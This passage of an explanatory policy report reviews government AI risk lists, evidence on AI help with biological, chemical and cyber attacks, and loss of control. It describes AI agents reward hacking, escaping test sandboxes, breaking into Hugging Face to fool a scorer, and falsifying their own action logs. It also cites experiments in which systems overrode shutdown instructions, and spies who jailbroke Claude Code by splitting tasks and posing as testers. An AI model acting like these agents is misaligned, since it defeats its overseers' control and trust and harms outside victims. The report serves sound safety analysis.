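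The two scientific reports shouldn't count as independent confirmation of each other. Bengio chairs one and co-chairs the other, and two UN panel members, Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir, advised on the safety report. The panel also cites the safety report for its point about developer goodwill.

### The United States from 2023 to spring 2026

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 two days before the Bletchley summit opened. It defined a class of "dual-use foundation models", large general-purpose models that perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The order gave three examples of such tasks:

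1. making it much easier for non-experts to build or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
2. enabling powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically;
3. escaping human control through deception or obfuscation.

The definition covered a model's underlying abilities even if the developer had added safeguards to stop customers from using them. Companies that trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations had to tell the government about their plans, security measures and safety test results. This requirement covered only disclosure, but it attached a legal duty to dangers that the summit declarations merely described. Biden also used the order to warn of disinformation, displaced workers and stifled competition.

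His administration also helped found an international network of AI safety institutes, whose ten initial members wanted "a common technical understanding of AI safety risks and mitigations", according to NIST, the US standards agency.

President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. In a new order three days later, he described some existing policies as barriers to American innovation but did not dispute that the dangers existed. That June the Commerce Department renamed the US AI Safety Institute as CAISI and told it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks". The department's examples included cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, but not loss of control.

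The administration's AI Action Plan, which followed in July 2025, has the same emphasis. It warns that the most powerful systems may soon pose new national security risks, and names cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. It asks CAISI to evaluate frontier models for these risks, and tells federally funded laboratories to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their customers. The plan also acknowledges that experts don't fully understand how frontier models work, and proposes research on interpreting and controlling them. But it presents this lack of understanding mainly as an obstacle to using AI in defence and other sensitive work, and doesn't suggest that a system might evade human control.

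So two of Biden's three examples remained after the change of president, and the third, loss of control, mostly disappeared. Misuse fits easily into a national security policy because it involves an enemy, such as a terrorist or a hostile state. An administration that accepts loss of control as a danger has to believe that an American company could cause a disaster without anyone intending harm, which is harder to reconcile with a promise to build AI as fast as possible.

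In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding software flaws that the company kept it from the public and gave it to selected organisations to improve their defences. One of the flaws, described by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Concern returned to the top of the US government in May, when the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that Washington and Beijing would set up a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy republished an account of his remarks in *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026). The block on Mythos and Trump's order on voluntary testing both came before the end of June.

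Officials could take Mythos seriously without accepting any theory about superintelligence, because it had found real flaws in widely used software. The government responded once it had a demonstration, which lends some support to those who want to wait for firm evidence before regulating. But that demonstration came from a company that chose to hold its model back. Another developer might have released a similar model first, and officials would then have learned of the danger at the same time as the public.

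### British, European and Chinese assessments

British officials have attached probabilities to some of their warnings, which no summit has done. In May 2025 the National Cyber Security Centre, part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, judged that AI would "almost certainly" make cyber intrusions more effective and more frequent by 2027. That phrase means a probability of roughly 95 percent or more in British intelligence assessments. The estimate doesn't show how likely a catastrophic attack is.

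The government published two broader papers shortly before the Bletchley summit. One, a discussion paper on frontier AI, describes help with biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, disinformation, job losses and loss of control, and notes that a few companies may come to dominate the market. The other assesses generative AI up to 2025. Officials expected the technology to amplify existing threats more than it created new ones, and thought the need for physical materials would almost certainly remain an obstacle to sophisticated physical attacks. This judgment about marginal risk is a useful corrective to warnings that describe the information a model can provide but ignore what an attacker would still have to buy and build.

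In a speech in October 2025, Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, also raised the risk of losing control of AI. He said his staff needed to consider autonomous AI systems that "may evade human oversight and control", which he called a potential future risk.

The EU's list has the most direct consequences for developers. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, specifies four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signing is voluntary, but signatories must assess all four risks for each of their most capable models. They can use the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code lists concentration of power and threats to economic security only as examples of other risks developers should consider.

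In September 2025, a Chinese national standards committee released the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 under the direction of the country's internet regulator. The framework is guidance, not law. It warns that AI could spread knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, automate cyberattacks, sway public opinion and disrupt the job market. Its section on loss of control raises concerns similar to those of Bengio and Hinton, including that a future system could acquire resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control. The framework says much less about how a state might abuse AI against its own citizens.

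### Where the official lists agree

The table omits the Paris and New Delhi declarations because they set priorities for AI and don't list its dangers in comparable terms. "In part" means a text mentions the subject only as an example, a contributing factor or a narrower problem, such as faked evidence in court.

| Text | Biological and chemical | Cyber | Loss of control | Manipulation | Concentration of power | Economic shock |
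|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British discussion paper, 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | In part | Yes |
| Order 14110's definition, 2023 (revoked) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Biological only | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Seoul ministers, 2024 | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| EU code of practice, 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | In part | In part |
| US AI Action Plan, 2025 | Yes | Yes | In part | In part | No | In part |
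| China's Framework 2.0, 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| International AI Safety Report, 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| UN panel, 2026 | Yes, as an evidence gap | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The article that GCSP republished describes cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, manipulation, and loss of control as four risks that nobody disputes. The first two are close to undisputed. Loss of control also appears on nearly every list, but the current US administration, which oversees most of the leading developers, has given it the least attention. The article also describes this risk as the most debated and the hardest to define.

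Although governments agree on a list of dangers, none of these texts sets a risk threshold. The EU code lets each developer decide how much risk is acceptable, subject to the regulator's scrutiny. An official who wanted to refuse a release could cite many governments on which harms to worry about, but no common standard for how unlikely those harms must be.

Only the UN panel treats concentration of power as a major danger in its own right. Governments have a conflict of interest in judging this danger, since a state with privileged access to the best models would hold some of that power. Requiring approval before release could make the problem worse, because officials would then decide which models everyone else may use.

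## How strong is the evidence on biological, chemical and cyber attacks?

Biological, chemical and cyber attacks appear on almost every official list of AI dangers, but the evidence for these risks is uneven. Models can now break into simulated company networks without human help, and spies have used a model to attack real organisations. In biology, models score well on written tests, but the largest public laboratory trial found no significant benefit to beginners from using them, and the models it tested are more than a year old. Researchers have published much less about chemical weapons.

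### What a model could add to a biological or chemical attack

A model can explain scientific papers to someone with little training, help plan a project and suggest why an experiment failed. Much of this information is online, but a person using a search engine has to find the pieces and fit them together. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, Jasper Götting of SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, calls the gap between using a model and using a search engine "a pretty stark qualitative difference".

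An attacker who used AI would still need materials, equipment and practical skill. Olvera, in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, accepts that AI helps with research and planning, but argues that most of the later work is physical and that every step has to succeed. If an attack took seven steps, each with a 50 percent chance of success, the plan would succeed less than 1 percent of the time. This calculation assumes only one attempt at each step. But by the same calculation, a model that raised the chance of success at each step from 50 to 70 percent would raise the overall chance to about 8 percent.

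Experience supports some of Olvera's scepticism. In the 1990s the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, laboratories and trained scientists, yet its attempted biological attacks failed. It did kill more than a dozen people with nerve gas. Chemical weapons may therefore be easier for a small group to use, though they don't spread from person to person.

There is little public evidence on how much AI would help with chemical weapons. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a December 2025 summary by the UK's science department (DSIT), reports that models outperform PhD-level researchers on tests of biological and chemical knowledge. But a knowledge test can't show whether someone could make, store and deliver a weapon. DSIT also wrote that models were helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work that was previously beyond them. A much larger experiment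 two months later had less dramatic results.

### Testing beginners in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) describes a trial run in the summer of 2025. The researchers gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience eight weeks to complete five tasks that together model the process of producing a virus. The trial used a virus that isn't known to cause disease. The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus the best models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with the filters against dangerous requests switched off. Participants received goals and a stocked laboratory, but no instructions.

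The main measure was whether a participant completed the three core tasks. Four people in the model group (5.2 percent) and five in the internet group (6.6 percent) did so. The model group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant across all participants. The strongest sign of a benefit was in growing cells, where 69 percent of the model group succeeded, compared with 55 percent of the internet group. Among participants who attended nearly every session, the gap on that task was slightly wider and statistically significant.

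Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also pooled the results of all the tasks. They estimated that access to a model made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Access could therefore have moderately reduced the chance of success, had no effect, or more than doubled it. The estimate for the whole core sequence was about 1.3, again with a wide interval, so there is no sign that small gains multiply from step to step. The researchers devised the pooled analysis afterwards, so it deserves less weight than the comparison they had registered in advance.

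The trial was also less sensitive than the researchers had planned. They had expected 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the model group to finish. At the actual completion rates, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. This makes the trial decent evidence against a very large benefit from these models but weak evidence against a moderate one.

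### Why newer models might do better

Most participants' work relied on models such as OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4. GPT-5 became available to them only in the last weeks of the trial, and developers have released several generations of models since. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of "worst-case frontier risk".

How much newer models would help depends on why the beginners failed. A better chatbot would make little difference if they lacked manual skill, and participants in both groups did rate YouTube as more helpful than any single model. But SecureBio and RAND, an American research organisation, later analysed the participants' transcripts and found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, according to Homeland Security News Wire. In Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, described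 answers that "looked plausible but were wrong". Developers can reduce that kind of error, so newer models could help beginners more.

Models help beginners more when the work is entirely on a computer. Zhang and colleagues tested beginners on eight sets of such biology tasks relevant to biosecurity, and those with a model were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026). On SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, which covers how to fix failed experiments, leading human experts scored 22 percent on average and beginners with a model scored 28 percent. The latest models working alone scored between 55 and 61 percent, Hindustan Times reported. The scores come from different studies, but they suggest that beginners don't make full use of a model, perhaps because they can't tell a good answer from a bad one.

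People with some training may gain more than beginners for the same reason. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* raises this possibility for users with university-level knowledge of biology, who can ask more precise questions and judge the replies. Hong and colleagues excluded anyone with more than two weeks of relevant laboratory practice, so their trial can't confirm or rule this out.

No comparable laboratory trial of 2026 models appears to have been published. The nearest recent study, in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), compared the developer's new model, Beam, with the open-weight model Kimi K3 by having 20 participants write plans, without any laboratory work. The difference was not statistically significant, one outlier distorted the averages, and the developer concluded that neither model offers "material bio uplift". That conclusion is too strong, because a trial of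 20 people can easily miss a substantial effect, and a comparison between two models can't show how much either one helps beyond what a search engine provides.

### The developers' own verdicts on biology

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google tightened their biological safeguards in 2025 as a precaution, and none claimed to have shown that a beginner could succeed. Developers make these decisions by setting dangerous-capability thresholds, which describe what a model must be able to do before it needs stronger safeguards. Anthropic uses two for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 concerns known weapons and people with basic technical training. CB-2 concerns novel weapons, which could do more damage than anything in the past and would normally require experts. Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview separately for each threshold, as described in its system card, the report a developer publishes on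 a model's tests and safeguards. In the June 2026 system card for the later Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that the model without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that it had not crossed CB-2.

That verdict is compatible with the laboratory trial, because the trial tested undergraduates learning basic laboratory skills and the verdict concerns well-resourced attackers. But the verdict is harder to check. Hong and colleagues published their completion rates and statistical methods, while a threshold verdict combines test scores with the judgement of the company's staff and advisers about what counts as "significant" help. A company also has a commercial reason to find that its model falls below a threshold that would require costlier safeguards. So a company's admission that its model could help skilled attackers is better evidence than its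 assurance that the model falls below the next threshold.

### Breaking into simulated networks

Cyberattacks take place on computers, so researchers can test much more of the process directly than they can for biological or chemical attacks. A model can search software for flaws, write code that exploits them and use each machine it breaks into to reach the next. But these abilities don't guarantee an attacker initial access to a well-protected network, and the attacker still has to avoid detection by security staff.

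UK AISI measures these abilities on cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model can attack without harming anyone. One range, "The Last Ones", requires 32 steps, from exploring a company's network to taking it over completely. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* estimates that the attack would take human experts 20 hours. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in three of ten attempts, and completed 22 steps on average. A later version of the same model finished in six of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 in three of ten, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

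The Last Ones is an easy target in several respects. The model starts with access to the network, nobody is defending it, and setting off an alarm carries no penalty. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own.

UK AISI spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The goal was to gain administrative control of the fictional company's research systems. Security specialists reviewed the design, and the builders did not deliberately include a route to the goal. On December 1, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that the two OpenAI models had solved the range in every completed run.

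| Range | What the model has to do | Results |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Take over a weakly defended company network in 32 steps | Mythos Preview: 3 of 10, then 6 of 10 for a later version; GPT-5.5: 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Attack an industrial control system in seven steps | Later version of Mythos Preview: 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | Find its own way through a hardened company network | GPT-6.2 Astra: 12 of 12; GPT-6 Astra: 11 of 11 completed runs; GPT-5.6 Sol: none |

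The models formed hypotheses about the network, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). An attacker could afford many failed attempts at that price.

The result also has important limits. UK AISI switched off the models' safeguards against cyber misuse. The network had automated protection but no security team to investigate alarms, and one of the defences built into Windows was off for technical reasons. A configuration error also let the models reach internal systems sooner than the researchers intended, though without login credentials. Mathur explains in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that UK AISI plans to correct this and to test models separately from outside and inside the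 network.

Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre warned that the test doesn't prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own, because his agency often finds weak security. He noted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* that the simulated network may be better protected than many real ones.

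### How fast cyber capabilities are growing

UK AISI also tracks the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete, measured by how long each task takes a human expert. Under its test conditions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded 80 percent of the time on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. In November 2025 the institute estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months, which would mean nearly sixfold growth in a year instead of threefold. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

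These estimates are rough at the top end, because only six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the newest models complete nearly all of them. AISI also limits how much computing each model may use, which keeps the scores comparable but understates what a determined attacker could get. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus Research, a separate group that tested models against ten security professionals, found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024. The two groups used different tasks and found similar growth, but neither result shows how long it will last.

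### OpenAI's "Critical" designation

In September 2026 OpenAI declared GPT-6 Astra the first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. A model reaches that level if it can either find unknown flaws and build working attacks on them "in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human intervention, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

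OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that its model Astra got a perfect score on a benchmark of known vulnerabilities. OpenAI worried that Astra had seen some of the answers in training, so it built a second test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. During that test, Astra discovered and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In assessments led by human experts, it also found and combined unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system.

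Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation, reached a more restrained conclusion. It found that offensive use of the model could pose "meaningful risk to real-world systems", but that the model did not succeed against fully hardened targets. Astra also scored 52 percent on evading detection, compared with 51 percent for its predecessor. The evaluators may disagree partly because they defined "hardened" differently. Three months later, Astra solved Zero Energy with only a goal and no planted route, which supports OpenAI's designation. But nobody was watching the network, so it barely tested evasion, the skill in which Irregular saw almost no improvement.

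This designation worked against OpenAI's interests, unlike a verdict that a model is safe. The company delayed parts of Astra's development and release and initially restricted access to its most advanced cyber capabilities. OpenAI could have gained some publicity from announcing such a powerful product, but the people who maintain the affected software can confirm the unreported flaws.

### Attacks outside the laboratory

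In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used its coding tool, Claude Code, to try to spy on about 30 companies and government agencies. The attackers got into a few of them. They posed as employees of a security firm carrying out authorised tests, and split the operation into tasks that looked innocent on their own. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work, with people making a few important decisions. Claude's output also contained errors, such as supposedly stolen passwords that didn't work.

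This is stronger evidence of danger than any test on a cyber range, because the victims were real and had their own defences. But it comes from the company whose product the spies used, and outsiders have seen few of the technical details. It is also unclear what the model added. A state intelligence service can hire skilled hackers, so Claude may have saved it labour without making a new kind of attack possible.

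Other real-world evidence is harder to interpret. Engadget attributes days of disruption at Britain's Department for Work and Pensions to "an AI-powered hack", a phrase that could cover anything from a well-written phishing email to an autonomous break-in. The Hugging Face break-in was real, but no malicious user directed it. Sceptics point out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on several cyber tests and was released without catastrophe, an argument Epoch AI recounts in its review of the evidence on Mythos. The absence of a catastrophe counts against the most alarming predictions, but it is weaker evidence of what would happen without safeguards, because GPT-5.5's users didn't have the unrestricted model that testers get.

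### Must someone show the marginal risk?

In their influential paper *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argue that claims about a model's risk should be based on its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to what already exists. Anyone making such a claim should specify the threat, establish how serious it is without the model and what defences exist, and then show what the model adds. They should also consider how easily society could adapt its defences, and state their assumptions. The paper is about open-weight models, but its reasoning applies more widely. Kapoor and colleagues reviewed the research then available on cyber and biological misuse and found that it did not establish the marginal risk. Some studies, for instance, showed that a model could provide dangerous information but did not check whether the same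 information was on the internet.

Later evidence on cyber attacks meets much of this demand. Astra solved Zero Energy and GPT-5.6 Sol could not, so the newer model clearly has abilities the older one lacks. No search engine can work out a new path through an unfamiliar network. UK AISI tested these models working alone, so how much they help a human attacker is still unmeasured. They probably help criminals who lack skilled staff more than spies who already have such staff.

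In biology, by contrast, Hong and colleagues ran the comparison that Kapoor and colleagues had found missing, with an internet-only control group, and found no significant difference. Someone who will accept restrictions only after a marginal risk is demonstrated in physical laboratory work can reasonably say that researchers have not yet demonstrated one. The fourfold gain on digital tasks supports a narrower claim about planning and analysis.

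But it matters who bears the burden of proof. Kapoor and colleagues put it on those who say a model is dangerous, whereas affirmative safety would have the developer show that the added risk is small. The trial's upper limit of 2.6 on the benefit for a typical task is the kind of evidence a developer could offer, if it came from a current model and a larger trial. Those who say a model is dangerous may have no direct proof that it makes a biological attack possible until one happens, because no ethics board would let volunteers try to make a dangerous pathogen.

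The choice of baseline can also make a risk look smaller than it is. Beam's developer compared its model with Kimi K3, which makes sense if an attacker could download Kimi K3 instead. But if every developer compares its model with the best one already available, each release may add little risk while the total keeps growing. A regulator would need to compare new models with a fixed baseline as well, such as what people could do with the internet alone.

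The cyber capabilities of openly available models are improving quickly. AISI found in 2026 that leading open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for models released in 2025. Withholding a closed model therefore delays wide access to similar capabilities by months, and the value of that delay depends on how defenders use it.

### The same skills in defence

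Defenders can use a model that finds software flaws to repair them before anyone else discovers them. OpenAI began reporting the two flaws Astra found during its tests to the software's maintainers. *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes how UK AISI's engineers used frontier models to look for mistakes in the setup of their own research platform. Strict safeguards can hinder this kind of work, because a request to find a weakness looks much the same whether it comes from an attacker or the network's owner. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to interfere with some legitimate security work at launch, and planned to widen access for defenders later.

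Finding a flaw helps defenders only if someone fixes it. The National Cyber Security Centre now advises organisations to patch their systems within hours instead of days, and to take old systems offline if they can't maintain them. A hospital or water company that depends on 20-year-old software may be unable to do either, so a model that helps attackers and defenders equally could leave it worse off.

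In biology, the same abilities could help researchers understand diseases and develop medicines and vaccines. Britain has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab to pursue these benefits and prevent misuse, with £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. The start-up Radical Numerics has built a model that it says can recognise both natural and AI-engineered pathogens. But these defences take effect more slowly than a software patch. Even if a model designed a good vaccine in a day, people would still have to test, manufacture and distribute it while an outbreak spread.

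## How strong is the evidence that people could lose control of AI?

Unlike the attacks described in the last section, loss of control doesn't require a person who intends harm. Until 2026, most of the evidence for it came from laboratory experiments. Then, in July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems without being told to. The incident shows that agents can pursue aims their developer never set, and can do so for days without the developer noticing, but it doesn't show that people would be unable to stop them.

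### What would have to go wrong

In September 2026 the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published a brief on the incident, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*. The brief defines loss of control as people no longer being able to reliably direct, constrain or stop a system. The word "reliably" sets a demanding standard for control, since a company that switches off a misbehaving agent once may not be able to do so the next time.

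Bengio, the panel's co-chair, said people could lose control of an AI system that has a misaligned goal, is capable enough to pursue it, and operates in an environment that doesn't prevent it from doing so. An agent with a misaligned goal does limited damage if it has little skill or if its developer has properly confined it.

By the panel's definition, a system has a "goal" if its actions consistently work together towards some result, even if it isn't conscious and doesn't want anything. The panel calls the system misaligned if that result conflicts with what the user intended. Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* quotes the brief on how this differs from an ordinary mistake. A chatbot that gets a date wrong will usually improve as developers make it more competent, but greater competence makes a system with the wrong goal better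 at reaching it.

Training can produce such a goal without anyone choosing it. Suppose a developer trains an agent to write software and rewards it each time a program passes an automatic check. The developer wants programs that work, but the reward depends only on the check. If the agent happens to find a way to make the check report a pass without writing a working program, it earns the same reward, and training makes it more likely to do this again. After enough of these rewards, the agent may look for ways around the check on new tasks too.

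Researchers call this reward hacking, or reward tampering if the agent interferes with the scoring process itself. The UN's summary of *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, mentions both among the ways training can go wrong. According to Rudaw, the panel had reported in July that AI systems in controlled experiments overrode their own safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Researchers often design such experiments to provoke bad behaviour, so the results show what a system can do more clearly than how often it would do it in normal use.

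### The Hugging Face incident

The break-in began during a test of how well OpenAI's models could attack software. In the test, called ExploitGym, an agent receives a program with a known flaw and has to exploit that flaw. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards so that the results would reflect what the models could do.

METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do on their own, sent two staff members to OpenAI afterwards, with a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate. These agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them later took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95 percent of the agents involved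 ran on a research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public.

The trouble seems to have started with faulty tasks. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the target programs cannot be exploited in the intended way, which they had not planned. Agents given impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat, then shared what they learned. One agent assigned hundreds of tasks to others. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances of success but gave the group useful information.

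METR had access to the agents' written reasoning and concluded that the main aim of the break-in was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. The first accounts, such as Fortune (2026) in July, had described the models as searching Hugging Face's datasets for solutions that would let them pass the test. Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the codes that counted as proof of success. But they assumed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the codes, and they spent days trying to get around this check. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the codes.

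By OpenAI's account, the agents ran code in Hugging Face's live systems, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. The attack ended in stages:

- **July 12:** Many of the agents' runs stopped early in the day, for reasons the investigators could not establish.
- **July 13:** Hugging Face cut off the remaining access.
- **July 16:** Hugging Face announced that it had contained an attack by an autonomous agent. It had reported the attack to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.
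- **July 19:** OpenAI noticed suspicious activity inside its own network, where agents had meanwhile compromised parts of its research infrastructure.
- **July 20:** OpenAI connected this activity with the break-in, told Hugging Face and began to contain the agents.

So the victim stopped the attack on its systems a week before the developer knew that its own agents were behind it.

OpenAI had already missed or failed to act on several warning signs, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In May it accidentally gave agents training tasks that depended on files they could not reach, and one of them left a note for other agents: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" By the end of that month agents were passing notes regularly, and an internal team had seen one of them using the internet without permission. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised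 an alarm, and staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym test but advised that there was no need to stop it. A week later the agents' activity overwhelmed a shared internal system. OpenAI took that system offline, made changes and resumed its cyber tests on July 7, but agents got out again the next day.

METR's report is the best public evidence about the agents' behaviour, but its investigators worked under several constraints. They spent six days at OpenAI, which set the period they could examine and could redact non-public information. They could not question the main research model because OpenAI had deactivated it. They had far too much material to read, so they relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, to analyse it. They found no sign that these agents had lied to them but could not rule it out. METR also admits that it made some editorial decisions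 partly to keep companies willing to invite investigators in future.

### Other incidents in 2026

UK AISI disclosed that same month that agents in its own cyber tests had taken 19 unsanctioned actions across 10 of 122 runs, or about 8 percent of runs. This figure is more useful than what most incident reports provide because it includes the runs in which nothing went wrong. It doesn't give a rate for everyday use, since cyber tests ask agents to attack things, and the count of actions doesn't show how serious each one was. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that OpenAI later said the UK AISI incident was separate from the Hugging Face break-in.

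At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organisations during misconfigured tests, Anadolu Agency reported. Google and Meta have also disclosed incidents. The Greek news site eKriti reported that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had left their restricted environments and entered government or company websites.

These disclosures make it harder to blame the problem on one company or one unusual model. But they don't show whether such behaviour is becoming more common. Companies began looking for it much more carefully after July, so the number of known incidents could rise even if the actual rate stayed the same. Companies also choose what to disclose and in how much detail.

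### A security failure or a training failure?

Some of what happened at OpenAI looks like an ordinary security failure. The company ran agents with strong hacking skills in an environment they could escape from, removed some of the safeguards it uses for customers, and didn't act on its alarms. The UN panel calls this the "default interpretation". Its brief lists failures in network isolation, credential handling, monitoring and response. OpenAI says the safeguards on its public products would have flagged the agents' behaviour as unsafe. METR also thinks the company's cyber filters would probably have blocked many of the actions, though it did not test this.

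If this reading is right, developers mainly need better containment. About 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, have asked for an international body to set containment standards and keep a register of serious incidents. They also want developers to keep frontier models physically disconnected from outside networks at first. Hugging Face's staff were relatively calm about the agents' intentions. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the company's technical account, told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously.

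A more worrying reading rests on what the agents wrote while they worked. Their instructions were to use only the intended flaw. METR found from their reasoning that they recognised the attack on Hugging Face as unethical and outside their task, but treated it as useful to the group's research and worth joining to help their "peers". Of the 533 agents that had been in contact with the group for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90 percent quickly joined it. At least one agent judged the plan malicious and refused.

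The agents also tried to hide what they were doing. At least a fifth of those that METR studied showed clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions, and about 7 percent of the records contained small falsifications, apparently made as experiments. In the cases METR saw, the agents reasoned about deceiving the automatic scorer, not people. That is only partly reassuring, because people investigating an incident rely on the same records.

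The panel's "more insidious and grave concern" is that current training may produce agents that "adopt goals of their own", break safety rules they know about and hide what they have done. If that is the cause, better containment would still help, but developers would have to keep improving it as their agents got better at finding gaps.

Both readings can be true, since the break-in required a weak environment and agents disposed to exploit it. OpenAI's security failures explain how the agents got out, but not why most of them joined an attack that they described in their own reasoning as out of bounds.

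Yet the evidence doesn't establish that current training methods generally produce agents like these. METR was not asked to investigate how training led to the behaviour. One OpenAI researcher noted that the company had trained some agents to collaborate, so they may have treated messages from other agents as instructions. OpenAI also reports that it trained the research model while agents could exchange notes and reach the internet without permission. Training may therefore have rewarded this behaviour directly. If so, a faulty set-up at one company was part of the cause. The Decoder reported that METR has called for independent investigations into whether such misbehaviour can be traced to particular training runs. Until those are done, it will be unclear how far the problem extends beyond the models in which it has been found.

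On either reading, people made the decisions that led to the break-in. In an essay on the panel's July report, Tech Policy Press objected that the panel's definition of AI hides the people who design and train these systems. The same criticism applies to any account in which agents "adopt" goals. OpenAI chose the rewards, the tasks and the safeguards, and its staff decided in June to let the test continue.

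The panel cautiously avoids predicting a severe loss of control, or estimating how likely one is or when it might happen. But it does not treat this uncertainty as a sign that AI will remain controllable, and it points out that stopping these agents doesn't show that people could stop more capable ones. This is a fair reading of the evidence but doesn't independently confirm it, since the panel drew on accounts from OpenAI, Hugging Face and METR. Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, went further in a personal essay on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, calling the incident "a major warning shot" and adding that it might be the last one.

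### From a break-in to a catastrophe

For an incident like this to become a lasting loss of control, the agents would have to keep operating after people tried to shut them down. They would probably also need to copy themselves to computers their developer does not control. If AI could do most of the research needed to build better AI, systems might acquire these abilities faster than people could prepare. The evidence for each of these steps is weaker than the evidence that agents sometimes break instructions.

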